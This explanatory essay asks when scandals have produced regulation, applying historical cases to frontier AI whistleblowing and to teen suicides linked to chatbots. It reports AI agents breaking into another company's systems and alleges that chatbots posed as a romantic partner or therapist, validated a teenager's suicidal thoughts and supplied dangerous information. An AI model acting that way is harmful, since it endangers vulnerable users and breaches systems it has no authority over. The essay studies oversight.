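# Frontier AI and the conditions under which exposure has led to regulation

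## How exposure has led to regulation and the four conditions behind it

Many of the laws that govern medicines, food, banks and tobacco followed a scandal in which a company had sold something dangerous or dishonest and kept the facts from the public. Exposure here means making such facts public, whether by an insider, a journalist, a court or an investigator. Exposure has often not led to new laws, but where it has, four conditions tend to recur: identifiable victims, damning internal documents, a regulator that already had authority, and a harm that lay people can understand.

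Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. These companies had their own exposures between 2024 and 2026. Former employees published an open letter about the agreements that kept them quiet, families sued over deaths that they linked to chatbots, and AI agents broke into another company's systems. California passed a law, SB 53, that protects some of the people who report such dangers. Whether exposure is leading to regulation in this industry, as it did in older ones, depends in part on how consistent that pattern was.

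### From hidden harm to statute

At first, only the company can see the harm, because it holds the test results, the complaints or the formula. The harm is then disclosed when an employee copies files, a laboratory analyses a sample, or a committee uses its subpoena power (the legal power to demand papers and testimony) to obtain the company's mail. Public attention follows if newspapers and broadcasters cover the matter. Officials then open an inquiry, which may involve inspections, legislative hearings or a prosecutor's investigation. The last step is a statute, which needs a text to vote on and then a majority. Real cases return to earlier steps because an inquiry often uncovers more than the first disclosure did.

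Attention matters because it changes who takes part. Normally, the companies that a rule would bind care about it a great deal, and nearly everyone else ignores it. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper of Oxford and Taeku Lee of Harvard describe scandal as a way around that imbalance, because it brings a large, angry public into a fight that had been between lobbyists and a few officials. Culpepper adds that somebody still has to push a reform through while the opportunity lasts. One of his examples is a Californian property developer who collected signatures for a privacy law, pressed legislators to pass it and then defended it against the industry.

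The four conditions affect different steps between exposure and regulation. An identifiable victim is a named person or organisation whose injury an outsider can show and trace to a product or company. People often learn that a harm exists from a cluster of such cases, and the victims later serve as witnesses and plaintiffs. Their effect on mass opinion is less certain, since stories of individual victims added little in Culpepper and Lee's experiments.

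A damning internal document is a company's own record showing that it knew of a danger it denied, hid or ignored. The company can then no longer plead ignorance, and the harm looks like wrongdoing rather than misfortune. Culpepper's example in the interview is the bank Goldman Sachs, which gave a Senate subcommittee some two million emails, believing nobody would read them. The staff did, and in 2010 they found employees calling an investment the bank was selling to its own clients a "shitty deal". By Culpepper's account, Republican opposition to the Dodd-Frank financial reform gave way within days, because no senator wanted to defend Goldman Sachs on television. He is sympathetic to this version of events, and the reform was well advanced by then, but the emails clearly made it harder to block.

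Standing authority is the legal power a public body already has over conduct when that conduct is exposed. It determines how soon anyone can compel an answer, seize a product or order a change, and whether new regulation requires legislation or only an agency rule.

Lay people can grasp a harm if a newspaper reader could follow it from cause to injury without an expert's help. Most legislators are lay readers too. Few people could have explained the securities at issue in the Goldman hearings, but a seller's contempt for his own product is easy to understand. A good document can therefore make a complicated harm somewhat easier to grasp.

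### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infection, for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's chief chemist found the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required a test. From early September the company sent out 633 shipments.

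On 11 October the American Medical Association learned from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying. It asked Massengill what the medicine contained, isolated the poison in its own laboratory and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard from a New York physician three days later. Its inspectors found that the company already knew and had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, blunter message and put nearly all of its 239 field staff on the search. They followed order slips and local gossip, and one of them found a bottle on a mill worker's grave. Officials recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons the company had made, and the deaths came from the remaining amount, less than six gallons.

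Ballentine puts the death toll at more than 100 people in 15 states. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, counts 71 adults and 34 children. Their doctors and families could say who they were and what they had swallowed. One physician wrote that six of his patients, including his best friend, had died from the medicine, and a mother described to President Franklin Roosevelt how her small daughter had died.

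Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, so the FDA had little authority to act. It made 25 seizures, all for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and the drug contained no alcohol. Ballentine points out that if the label had read "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover the drug. Walter Campbell, the agency's commissioner, called the charge "technical and trivial". Massengill paid the maximum fine, which EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* puts at $26,000.

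Incriminating documents played no part in this case. The owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, denied responsibility and said that nobody at the firm could have foreseen the deaths. His claim was weak because the scientific literature already contained reports that diethylene glycol was toxic. Still, the evidence against him showed carelessness, and the closest thing to proof of concealment is the evasive first telegram.

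Congress nevertheless acted quickly. According to the FDA's history, a bill to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 had been stalled for five years, and the public outcry both got it moving and reshaped its provisions on drugs. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, a little over eight months after the first reports from Tulsa. The act required companies to prove a new drug safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes it as turning the FDA from a policing agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs into a regulator that oversees the evaluation of new ones.

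### The tobacco papers, 1994

The same statute was the FDA's only legal basis for regulating tobacco in the 1990s. On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Three weeks later Philip Hilts of The New York Times reported on internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. Within days Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and a long-standing critic of the industry, received a box of about 4,000 pages. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied them. In a 1963 memo Addison Yeaman, then Brown & Williamson's general counsel, had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

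The internal document was about as damning as one could be, because it showed that the company had known for three decades what its chief executive had just denied. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, a harm anyone could understand. The victims were identifiable people, but it was hard to hold the company responsible in any one case. Lung cancer takes decades to appear, and in a single lawsuit the company could blame another cause or argue that the smoker had accepted a familiar risk.

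In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule restricting the sale and advertising of tobacco to minors. The agency relied on the 1938 Act, which defines drugs to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The papers supported this legal argument as well as the political case for the rule. They helped to establish intent by showing that the companies knew what nicotine did to the body and designed cigarettes to deliver it.

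On 21 March 2000, in FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., the Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the Act requires a device to be safe for its intended use, so an agency that had found cigarettes dangerous would have to ban them. Congress had ruled out a ban, because the six tobacco laws it had passed since 1965 all assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority accepted that tobacco was perhaps the most serious threat to public health in the country, but held that the agency had no power to regulate it. Congress gave the agency that power in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Barack Obama signed on 22 June 2009, fifteen years after the leak.

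State attorneys general sued the tobacco companies under general law, a route California has since relied on with frontier AI. In November 1998 the largest manufacturers settled with 46 states for at least $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on their marketing. The exposure therefore had large effects long before it led to a regulator. That delay is hard to explain by a lack of standing authority alone, because the FDA had almost none in 1937 either, and a statute followed within months.

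### What researchers have found

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that pushes a problem onto the public agenda. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. The size of the effect depends on the event and on the people already working on the policy. In *After Disaster*, Birkland reports that outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleanup legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were intangible and whose politics were already polarised, had less concrete results. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*,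 describe focusing events as opening a window for change that works differently across periods and policy fields.

Under Birkland's 1998 definition, a focusing event must be sudden and uncommon, its harms must fall on a particular place or community, and policy makers and the public must learn of it at the same time. Elixir Sulfanilamide comes close to meeting this definition, but the tobacco papers do not, because the harm was slow and widespread and the industry had known about it for decades. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) argues that the definition is too narrow for this reason, and counts corporate scandals as focusing events. It defines a scandal as a transgression that is publicly revealed and receives intense coverage that carries public disapproval.

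The researchers also tested whether coverage changes minds. In France, Germany, Britain and the United States, 3,986 people completed two survey waves. In the second wave, some read a news article about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, and the others read a neutral article about an ordinary retailer. Readers of the scandal article wanted more regulation of technology companies in all four countries. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.32 in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The effect did not depend on whether readers leaned left or right, and anger accounted for part of it. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent between the two waves. The experiment measured stated opinion after one article, about a scandal that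 was already five years old. Its results support the link between disclosure and public demand for regulation, but do not show how legislators respond to that demand.

For the whole chain, from scandal to enacted rule, the broadest evidence comes from Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*. They collected corporate scandals and regulations in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015, searching each country's leading newspapers and the secondary literature and asking local experts to check the result. The collection covers accounting fraud and related financial misconduct such as bribery and investment schemes, and it holds 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations across 4,071 country-years. They then asked whether scandals in one period help to predict regulation in the next, once past regulation is taken into account. In simplified form:

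Regulation in year t = a + b × (scandals in years t−1 to t−3) + c × (regulation in years t−1 to t−3) + controls

Regulation and scandal are yes-or-no variables for each country and year, and their past values are three-year averages. The controls include national income, inflation and fixed differences between countries. A positive b means that rule makers tend to react to scandals. A second equation, with scandal as the outcome, tests whether regulation predicts scandals.

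Going from no scandal to at least one in each of the three preceding years raised the likelihood of new regulation by 6 percent, and the same change in past regulation raised the likelihood of a new scandal by 12 percent. Hail and colleagues offer several explanations for the second result. Companies may move their misconduct to areas that the new rule does not cover, enforcement may be weak, or officials may need an explicit rule before they can recognise misconduct. As an example of the last, they give the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made the bribery of foreign officials an offence and gave the American securities regulator the means to prosecute it. There were eight cases in the first ten years and more than fifty within twenty.

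The evidence that scandals precede regulation is mixed. Hail and colleagues found this pattern in 14 of the 26 countries when they tested each one separately. It was significant in emerging markets but not in developed ones, and it appeared only after 1946 and was absent from 1970 to 2015. They suspect that scandals had become too common by then for the test to work, since Britain had only six years without one in that period, but they also say that regulators may have become quicker. The study gives weak support for expecting the same pattern in frontier AI, because the leading companies are mostly American and the pattern is absent in developed markets and recent decades. A result about accounting rules may also not apply to a technology whose worst feared harms are physical.

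### Selected cases and the place of standing authority

Lists of scandals that produced laws are usually compiled by starting from the laws, so they leave out the exposures that produced none. Even if every famous reform followed an exposure involving children's deaths or an incriminating memo, we would need the failed exposures to know how often such evidence leads to reform. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a study of the 1938 Act, open by noting that it has become commonplace to claim that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They treat this claim as a narrative that competes with capture theory, the view that regulated industries end up steering their regulators. Their examples range from Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* to the Bhopal gas leak, which suggests that people apply the idea loosely.

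The study by Hail and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it includes scandals that were not followed by new rules. But its data cover only events that caused a public outcry, so they omit exposures that nobody noticed, which would show how often the sequence fails at its second step.

Cases that drew notice but did not lead to regulation are easier to find. Culpepper and Lee include some in their book *Billionaire Backlash*. Prospect, a British magazine, named American climate policy and cryptocurrency as fields where polarisation, disinformation and fragmented media have blunted the effect of scandal, even after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX arguably met three of the four conditions, since its customers lost money, its founder was convicted of fraud, and missing deposits are easy to understand. Polarisation is not one of the four conditions, but it also appears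 in Birkland's account of Three Mile Island.

The list also omits whether a bill was already pending. The 1938 Act had been pending for five years and the oil spill legislation for fourteen. Ballentine notes that the Drug Amendments of 1962 were also a pending bill, which Congress enacted after the thalidomide disaster in Europe. In such cases exposure determined when the law passed, but much of the drafting was already done. In 1994 no comparable tobacco bill was close to passage, and the tobacco lobby was far stronger than that of a drug company in Bristol, Tennessee. Those differences probably explain more of the gap between eight months and fifteen years than the state of the FDA's powers does.

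Standing authority is the least necessary of the four conditions, because exposure sometimes creates the regulator. Hail and colleagues mention the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which the Chinese government set up after investors rioted in Shenzhen in 1992. Legislation that followed the crash of 1929 created the American securities regulator. Existing authority does let a regulator act sooner. The FDA could pull a poison off the shelves in 1937 because it had a labelling offence to enforce, but it spent 1996 to 2000 defending a rule that it then lost because it lacked jurisdiction. Authority may also make a new statute less likely, since opponents can point to the powers that already exist.

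### A yardstick for frontier AI

Even with these reservations, the four conditions make a usable checklist. For each exposure, one can record whether each condition was present, partly present or absent when the facts came out, and what followed, with dates: an inquiry, enforcement under existing law, a new rule, a new statute, or nothing.

"Partly present" needs some care. Victims count as partly present when people can name them but the causal link is open to real dispute. Documents do when insiders testify to what a company knew without papers to prove it. Authority is partial when a public body can reach the conduct only by a side door, as the FDA did through the word "elixir". A harm is partly graspable when lay people understand the injury and lose the thread on how the product caused it, or when the injury is still only a forecast. Applied to the historical cases, the checklist gives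 this:

| Case | Identifiable victims | Damning internal documents | Standing authority | Harm lay people can grasp | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Present | Absent | Partly present | Present | Seizures and a fine at once; statute in June 1938 |
| Tobacco papers, 1994 | Partly present | Present | Absent for the FDA | Present | FDA rule in 1996, void from 2000; state settlements in 1998; statute in 2009 |

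Neither case in the table met all four conditions, so a statute can pass without all of them. Two cases are too few to show which condition matters most, though the law came faster where the victims were clearest. Regulation can also take time. Hail and colleagues looked for regulation one to three years after a scandal, and found much the same when they allowed a year or two more. Several of the frontier AI exposures date from the summer of 2026, so the absence of a statute by October is very weak evidence about whether they will lead to one.

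## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an exit agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper of Vox described the terms on 17 May, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

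The clause was hard to expose because its own existence had to be kept secret. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company had used such terms since at least 2019, and they became public only because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and then gave Piper the details. VentureBeat reported that Kokotajlo had joined expecting OpenAI to spend more on safety research as its systems improved, and that he left when it did not. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

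### The company's retreat

Piper's report came out the same week that OpenAI was already facing criticism over safety. The two leaders of its team on long-term AI risk, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just announced they were leaving, and the company had broken up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

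Four days after Altman's post, Vox published company papers that made these accounts harder to believe. One, a separation letter quoted in Hasnain's reading notes, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Kwon's signature was on it, and Altman's was on other papers. Gizmodo concluded that Altman probably did know. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but the episode resembles the tobacco leak of 1994.

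On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release people from existing clauses, except those that also bound OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

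Nobody outside could check how large that majority was. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that anyone still under the agreement could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compared the situation to a warrant canary, a company's notice that it has never received a secret demand for client data, which it takes down when one arrives. Few former employees had publicly confirmed their release, and the silence of the others could suggest that they were still bound. Kwon later told a group of senators that OpenAI had voided the clauses for all current and former employees.

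### The letter of 4 June

Twelve days after that retreat, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Seven were former OpenAI employees and four were current ones. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at the AI company Anthropic.

Six signatories, all current or former OpenAI employees, withheld their names. Former employees Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed openly, but all four signatories still at the company stayed anonymous. The new promises about equity had evidently not persuaded them that it was safe to be named. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

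The right-to-warn letter begins with risks that the AI companies had themselves acknowledged, including deeper inequality, manipulation, and a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. It argues that the companies have information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be ignoring the problem.

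Whistleblower law would not have helped much, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the signatories' concerns did not involve lawbreaking. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the United States has no single federal whistleblower statute. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only when government employees make them. Private-sector laws usually cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law, with New York the exception.

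One incident at OpenAI shows the gap. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, in a new version of Bing, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee reported the test and journalists asked questions. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, published by Senator Warren's office (2024), describes the episode but cites no law that the test broke. A Massengill chemist who had warned outsiders about the elixir in 1937 would have been in much the same position as the former OpenAI employee.

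A wider right would leave each employee to judge what counts as dangerous, and a mistaken or resentful one could give away commercial secrets. The signatories anticipated this objection and asked the companies for a different commitment in each of their four principles.

1. A company should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and should not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
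2. It should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It should support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

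The fourth principle goes furthest because it alone would protect someone who published a company's confidential records. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should release no more than necessary and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, they should try it first. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public.

### The complaint, the senators and the new policies

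In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, to act on the agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that they wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July and that the press covered the letter about two weeks later. The whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids hindering anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation.

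They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements were confidential even though they contained securities violations, and that employees had to waive the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

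The complainants had to prove only that the contracts might stop someone from talking to the SEC, not that any AI system was dangerous. They asked for enforcement despite OpenAI's reforms, arguing that other AI companies would otherwise keep imposing a "code of silence". Little is publicly known about the outcome. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a review by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, mentions no SEC action, but the commission seldom announces that it has dropped an inquiry.

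Brian Schatz and four other senators also wrote to Altman on 22 July. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March and that its handbook allowed employees to report to any government agency. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblowing, wrote to Altman on 1 August. A week later Warren and Trahan asked him how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, whether the company had penalised anyone who used it, and whether the handbook or an exit agreement would prevail if they conflicted. They asked for a reply by 22 August, but individual members of Congress cannot compel one.

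Warren and Trahan also said the open letter stated that its signatories had "lost confidence" in OpenAI. The letter doesn't say this, and its demands concern advanced AI companies in general. Kokotajlo had said something similar about his own resignation. The error is minor, but it made a letter about the whole industry look like a complaint about one employer.

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its internal rules for raising concerns. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2024) counted an AI safety problem as misconduct only if it violated a law, a regulation or company policy. It directed concerns about research plans and product launches to the teams in charge of them. The policy therefore had the same gap as the whistleblower laws, because it treated a danger that broke no rule as a business matter.

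The revised OpenAI policy (2026), dated 12 January 2026, corrects much of this. It has a separate category for any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision.

### How far the companies meet the four principles

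Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind had published no whistleblowing policy. The comparison below of the three companies is based on documents that were public by mid-2026.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism, no threat to equity | Largely met | Largely met | No published commitment |
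| 2. Anonymous route to board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met | Partly met | Details unpublished |
| 3. Freedom to raise concerns, including in public | Partly met | Partly met at most | Details unpublished |
| 4. Protection for publishing confidential facts as a last resort | Only where EU law requires it | No published commitment | No published commitment |

OpenAI's compliance with the first principle rests mainly on its promises of May 2024, which made an exception for mutual clauses. Its 2026 policy prohibits "any adverse action" against people who raise concerns, which would probably cover cancelling their equity. But the policy applies to people who work for OpenAI, and it protects former employees, whom the exit agreements silenced, only in an appendix for the European Union. Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according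 to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Google's code of conduct has a no-retaliation clause for employees and its extended workforce. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy beyond that code and has not explained why.

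On the second principle, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer anonymous channels, but these are not independent. OpenAI's compliance team runs the Integrity Line and may pass a safety concern to senior leadership or to a committee of the board. The company states that it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but employees cannot check this, and the signatories had asked for verifiable anonymity. AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team was of lawyers and executives, and found no way to appeal its decisions.

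Anthropic describes three channels in its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The anonymous channel uses NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and AIWI notes that the policy behind it does not cover every violation of law. None of the companies has published a route to an independent expert body.

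Internal channels also carry risk. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. That figure does not show how risky a single report is, since most people probably go to their employer first. Gaps in legal protection are clearer evidence of the risk. The Supreme Court held in Digital Realty that the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation rules protect only people who have also reported to the SEC, and a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court.

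The third principle covers speaking both to officials and to the public. OpenAI's staff may report to any government agency, or to Congress, without telling the company, but OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement issued with the policy that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The signatories had accepted a limit for trade secrets, but a ban on unauthorised disclosure of confidential information covers far more. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it protects external reporting, and Google said that it protects the confidentiality of people who report externally. Neither had put the details in a public policy.

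No company has adopted the fourth principle voluntarily. The closest equivalent is in OpenAI's EU appendix, which follows the European directive on whistleblowers. Under the appendix, a person may be protected for going to the press if nobody acted on an earlier report in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if an official report would invite retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Workers in the EU therefore already had legal protection close to what the thirteen signatories proposed in their most radical demand.

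### A labour dispute or an early sign

On the four conditions, the case is weak:

- **Identifiable victims:** absent. Nobody could name a person whom the feared dangers had injured, and OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.
- **Damning internal documents:** partly present. The leaked papers proved secrecy and undercut an executive's denial, but they did not show that OpenAI knew of a danger and hid it. For that the public had only the testimony of people such as Leike.
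- **Standing authority:** absent for the risks of AI. For the contracts it was partly present, because the SEC could reach them through securities law.
- **A harm lay people can grasp:** partly present. Anyone can understand a threat to take back earned pay, but the larger harm was still a forecast.

With so little evidence, one can reasonably read the episode as a labour dispute. Employees objected to their contracts, journalists took up the complaint and OpenAI withdrew the terms. The dates support this view, since OpenAI gave way on 23 May, before the letter existed, and had opened the Integrity Line in March or April, before Piper's first report. Juliette Powell, a New York University professor who has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that open letters from employees "alone don't amount to much" without public support, and doubted that large companies would accept and enforce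 such terms. She was largely right about the fourth principle. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman returned as chief executive, which suggests that the letter's thirteen signatories did not speak for the workforce. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questions how much of OpenAI's first published policy was public relations, given that it followed a damaging row.

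This reading leaves out the letter's argument about law. Legislators took up the signatories' wider complaint that the law does not address dangers that are still legal, whereas a dispute over contracts alone would have ended when OpenAI changed them. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect private employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law, and California's SB 53 protects some of those who warn of catastrophic risk. The resemblance does not prove that the letter led to either measure, since Congress had used the phrase "substantial and specific" for government employees for decades. Still, Grassley had written to Altman about the exit agreements nine months before he introduced his bill, so the agreements and the bill are probably linked.

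Sayidali and colleagues note that in finance, the Enron fraud led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 crisis led to Dodd-Frank, each with protections for whistleblowers. They want Congress to act on AI before a comparable disaster. They are advocates, and one of them, Karl Koch, leads AIWI, but their account of this history is accurate. If the four conditions explain when exposure leads to regulation, the letter should have produced very little, because it identified no victims and mostly described dangers that had not yet happened. It contributed to laws about who may speak, which burden a company less than limits on what it may build and so may need less public anger to pass.

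## Deaths linked to chatbots and the child-safety laws that followed

The signatories of the right-to-warn letter could not name anyone whom AI had hurt. Less than five months after they published it, a mother in Florida sued a chatbot company over the death of her fourteen-year-old son. By December 2026, dozens of families had brought similar suits, reporters and courts had made some of the companies' records public, and California had passed three laws on chatbots and children. These cases nearly fit the older pattern, although tracing a suicide to a chatbot is much harder than tracing a poisoning to a bottle of elixir was.

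### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people hold conversations with fictional characters played by a language model. Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to some of these characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and they returned in 2024 as part of a licensing deal that Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* puts at $2.7 billion.

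According to Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia's two main claims were that the company had no proper safeguards against the kind of relationship that drew her son away from his family, and that the service responded badly when he began to mention harming himself. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reports that she later told Congress a chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist, and that nothing in the product would have alerted an adult.

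The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit* (2025), a statement by some of Garcia's lawyers, called the decision "truly historic".

The dispute also raised the less noticed question of whether a chatbot is a product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective design even if nobody was careless, whereas people who sue a service provider usually have to prove negligence. Conway allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Lawyers have interpreted her ruling differently, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate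 Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open.

No court went on to resolve it. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Character.AI had added safety features for teenagers in December 2024, and in the autumn of 2025 it had announced that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In October 2026 it declared bankruptcy. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions the company's weak revenue as well as the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that litigation alone can bankrupt an AI company.

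### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California who had started using ChatGPT for homework help, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that over several months ChatGPT had validated their son's suicidal thoughts, isolated him from the people close to him and given him dangerous information.

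The Raines also argue that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Plaintiffs in design cases usually need to show that a safer design was feasible, and a filter the company already runs for another purpose is good evidence of that.

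OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of its reasons: the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and he had told it that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that if anything could be called a cause, it was Adam's misuse of the product, a defence that Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes at length.

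The first two points are serious, because courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, and a history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to show what difference the chatbot made. But the hundred referrals can also count against OpenAI, since they suggest that its system detected the danger many times and continued the conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards. The company has acknowledged that these became "less reliable" as conversations grew longer, as The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* also reports.

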